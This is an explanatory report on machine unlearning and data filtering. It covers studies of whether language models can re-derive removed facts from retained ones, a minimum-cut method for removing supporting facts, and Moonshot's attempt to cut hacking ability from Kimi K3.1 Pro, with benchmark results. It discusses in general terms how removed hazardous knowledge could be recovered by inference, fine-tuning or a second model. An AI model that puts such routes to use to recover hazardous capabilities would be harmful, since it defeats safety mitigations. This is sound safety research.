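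## Whether removed knowledge can be worked out from what remains

A model could relearn no faster than an oracle in every test and still give the removed answer if it can infer that answer from other things it knows. Suppose facts A and B together imply C, and a developer removes only C. A model that can reason from A and B may recover C when asked. To prevent this, the developer has to remove A or B too, weaken the model's reasoning, or teach it an exception for this conclusion.

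If a model can recover C by reasoning, removing C was not enough to keep people from getting it. This doesn't show that the unlearning method failed, because a model that never saw C in training could derive it just as easily.

### Three ways to block a deduction

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give a harmless example. Fact A is that Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross, and fact B is that Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross. From these it follows that Camila's child is Wyatt, which is C. (In a real family Wyatt might be her stepson, so the conclusion is only likely, but their dataset treats it as a rule.)

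If the developer removes A, the model loses a fact the developer wanted to keep, namely who Wyatt's father is. Removing A may not even be enough, because a model that retains the fact that Xavier's child is Wyatt can infer A from it. If the model also retains the facts that Wyatt has a sister and that her mother is Camila, it can infer C without using any fact about Xavier, so the developer has to remove one of those facts too.

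Weakening the model's reasoning would do far more harm. A model that couldn't infer a woman's children from her husband's would make mistakes about many other families, and one that couldn't combine two facts at all would be nearly useless.

An exception would preserve A, B and the general rule, and trained networks seem to have enough capacity to store one. But the model may learn an exception that covers only the wordings used in training, so a different prompt or a little fine-tuning could bypass it.

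Adding exceptions or weakening the model's reasoning also leaves A and B in the model. Someone can ask who Wyatt's father is and who Camila's husband is, then draw the conclusion themselves or with a second model. To prevent this, the developer has to remove some of the supporting facts.

### How many facts have to go

Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned if the facts the model retains no longer imply it under a given set of rules. To test this, they invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details, and wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships. They fine-tuned four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on these facts, then applied four unlearning methods to 55 of the relationships, one at a time.

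Preventing a model from deducing a single relationship can require removing more than ten facts, and there are often several minimal sets of facts whose removal would be enough. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the model forgets, calculated for the set that gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of all facts outside that set that the model keeps. If the set has ten facts and the model forgets eight of them, along with 138 of the other 690, recall and accuracy are both 0.8.

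No method reached 0.8 on both scores with any of the models. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which kept 77 percent of the other facts when recall was at least 0.8, losing about 160 facts to remove one. The target can still be deduced at a recall of 0.8, because by definition every fact in a minimal set must be removed. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little other loss, so testing only the target would not have revealed these problems.

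*Making LLMs Truly Forget* tests deliberately removing supporting facts from two larger, more recent models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. The targets were 100 relationships from the Harry Potter books. For example, one target was that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly.

Removing every supporting fact is unnecessary, since removing one from each route is enough. The researchers therefore look for a minimum cut, which is the set of facts that breaks every route they have found and has the lowest total when the model's confidence in each fact is added up. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.90 that Arthur is Ginny's father, 0.70 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.80 that Molly is Ginny's mother. The minimum cut removes Ginny's father and Ron's mother, for a total of 1.60. But if the model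 has also learned that Arthur and Molly are married, Ron can still be linked to Ginny through Arthur and then Molly. The minimum cut then removes both of Ron's parents, for a total of 1.65.

The table shows results for a version of NPO that also trains on retained facts. The first score for each model ranges from 0 (every route to the targets is as strong as before) to 1 (every route is broken). The second is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same.

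| Facts removed | Gemma: routes broken | Gemma: nearby facts | Qwen: routes broken | Qwen: nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Targets and a minimum cut | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

On Qwen, the minimum cut broke nearly as many routes as removing everything and did much less damage, but on Gemma it left many routes open. Removing only the targets had already broken some routes, perhaps because unlearning accidentally damaged the supporting facts, or because some targets supported others.

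The results got worse with more targets. Averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen, the score for broken routes fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. The search may have missed more of the routes to the additional targets. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid routes to the original 100 targets, while a map of relationships drawn from the books gave 2,794. A developer trying to remove a hazardous subject would not have such a map to check against.

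### Whether models make the inference

Both studies measure whether the supporting facts survive, but not whether the unlearned model would combine them to recover the removed fact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by giving the retained facts to a strong language model, which judges whether the removed fact follows. For example, a model might lose the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still know that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. The researchers found that the usual tests overestimate unlearning, and that even related facts in which a model has little confidence can undermine unlearning. The judge does the reasoning instead of the unlearned model, which seems fair because an attacker could use a strong model in the same way.

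Models are less reliable when they have to combine facts from their own weights. Cohen and colleagues found that edited models often missed consequences they could draw when the new fact was in the prompt. But models can sometimes infer facts that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on distances between known cities and a city identified only by a number. Each distance places the numbered city on a circle around a known city, and three such circles generally share only one point. The model could then say, without writing out any reasoning, that the numbered city was Paris. This ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

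This result is a problem for filtering training data. Each distance looks harmless alone, and a filter that searched for the hidden city's name would find nothing to remove.

### When attack and defence use the same skill

Many hazardous abilities are ordinary, dual-use skills put to a harmful purpose, rather than conclusions from a few listed facts. Suppose a program sets aside room for a name of 64 characters and copies in whatever the user types, without checking its length. A longer name overwrites whatever the program stores next to that space. A security reviewer has to understand this flaw to add the missing check, and an attacker needs the same understanding to exploit it. A model without that understanding would write insecure code.

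Other fields have similar overlaps. A doctor's knowledge of how the body works can also help someone harm it, and understanding people's fears helps in both comforting and manipulating them. Even following instructions accurately is dual-use, since it makes a model more useful to whoever gives the instructions.

The overlap is seldom complete, though. Modern systems have protections against simple attacks, and getting around them takes techniques that a reviewer may rarely need. A developer could try to remove knowledge of those techniques and leave general programming alone. This would work much better if the techniques are hard for a good programmer to reinvent.

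### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried something close to this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. It announced the model in October 2026 as open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to exploit software flaws had grown as Moonshot scaled up post-training, which turns a text predictor into a capable assistant. Moonshot traced this growth to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

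Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by the attacker.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3 percent for the earlier Kimi K3. The cuts therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.2-point improvement, or about a sixth. They also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which may matter to an attacker who needs one particular exploit to work.

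We would expect this if the model could work out most of what it needed from general programming skill. But there are at least two other explanations. One is that the filter may have missed a good deal of security material. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning, but gives no figure for how much remained.

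The model may also have had the knowledge from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of K3, and K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. If the cuts affected only the later training stages, as Maier's account suggests, anything K3 had learned about hacking from its original training text was still in the weights. More practice at general coding could then have taught the new model to use this knowledge better, without having to derive it. A more convincing test would be to train a model from scratch on carefully filtered text and then check whether coding practice alone enabled it to write exploits.

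K3 provides some evidence that hacking skill is not easily derived from general skill. In tests by British and American government institutes, it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, according to NIST, the American standards agency. The US models most capable at such attacks averaged 28.5 steps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If K3 learned partly by imitating other models, and their outputs contained little hacking, it may have gained general skill without the hacking skill that is supposed to follow from it. K3 may also have scored lower because it was a weaker model in general.

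### Why biology may be different

Even after long fine-tuning, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues had far less knowledge of hazardous biology, although they could use facts supplied in a prompt. The apparent sharp contrast with Kimi is not a fair comparison. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, about one four-hundredth as many as Kimi's, and were probably too weak to work out much of the missing knowledge. They were also trained on filtered text from the beginning and were tested on facts, whereas Kimi had to complete tasks.

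There is still good reason to expect a difference. One sample question from O'Brien and colleagues asks which mutations appeared consistently in a published experiment on how a virus spreads. The answer is a laboratory result, so someone with an excellent grasp of general biology might guess it but could not be sure without reading the paper or repeating the experiment.

A software flaw, by contrast, is present in the program's code. A model that has the code can read it, try an attack on its own copy of the program and find out within seconds whether the attack works. The model needs to remember very little about the flaw in advance, because the code contains the arbitrary details and general skill supplies much of the rest.

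The division does not exactly match the boundaries between subjects. Another of the sample biology questions asks what general properties an effective agent must have, and a good reasoner could partly guess the answer. In computer security, a well-chosen password is as arbitrary as a laboratory result, and programming skill will not reveal it. A developer would therefore have to judge each hazard separately.

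### What derivation costs

Even when someone can derive the removed knowledge, the derivation takes time and expertise, and the result may be wrong. If a derivation has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right only about 35 percent of the time. When it makes a mistake, the user needs enough expertise to find it. Removal can therefore deter people who could have followed ready-made instructions but can't check a model's reasoning.

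How much protection removing knowledge gives depends on how easily the user can test an answer. A failed software exploit may waste a few minutes, while a failed laboratory procedure can waste weeks and use up materials that are hard to obtain. Suppose a laboratory procedure depends on five settings, each with ten plausible values. That gives 100,000 combinations, far too many to try. If general knowledge narrows each setting to three values, only 243 combinations remain. Testing that many would still be a lot of laboratory work, but would take a computer very little time.

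As a model's reasoning improves, removed knowledge becomes easier to work out, sometimes abruptly. At 99 percent accuracy per step, a ten-step derivation succeeds about 90 percent of the time. If a 200-bit program can compute a list from retained data, removing the list offers hardly any protection once a model can write that program. Better reasoning helps much less with details that don't follow from anything else. It can suggest which experiments to try first, but somebody still has to do them or find the results.

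It might also be easier to remove facts from more capable models without losing others. With three of the four methods that Wu and colleagues tested, the two larger models generally kept around 10 percentage points more of the other facts at the same level of recall. The researchers suggest that larger models capture the connections between facts better, which may help them lose related facts together. But the largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and in the Harry Potter experiments, Gemma gave worse results than the other, slightly smaller model.

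The value of removal also depends on what else an attacker can use. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7 percent of the same hacking tasks. Anyone put off by the cuts to K3.1 Pro could download the DeepSeek model instead, so the cuts would hinder attacks much more if other developers of open models made them too.
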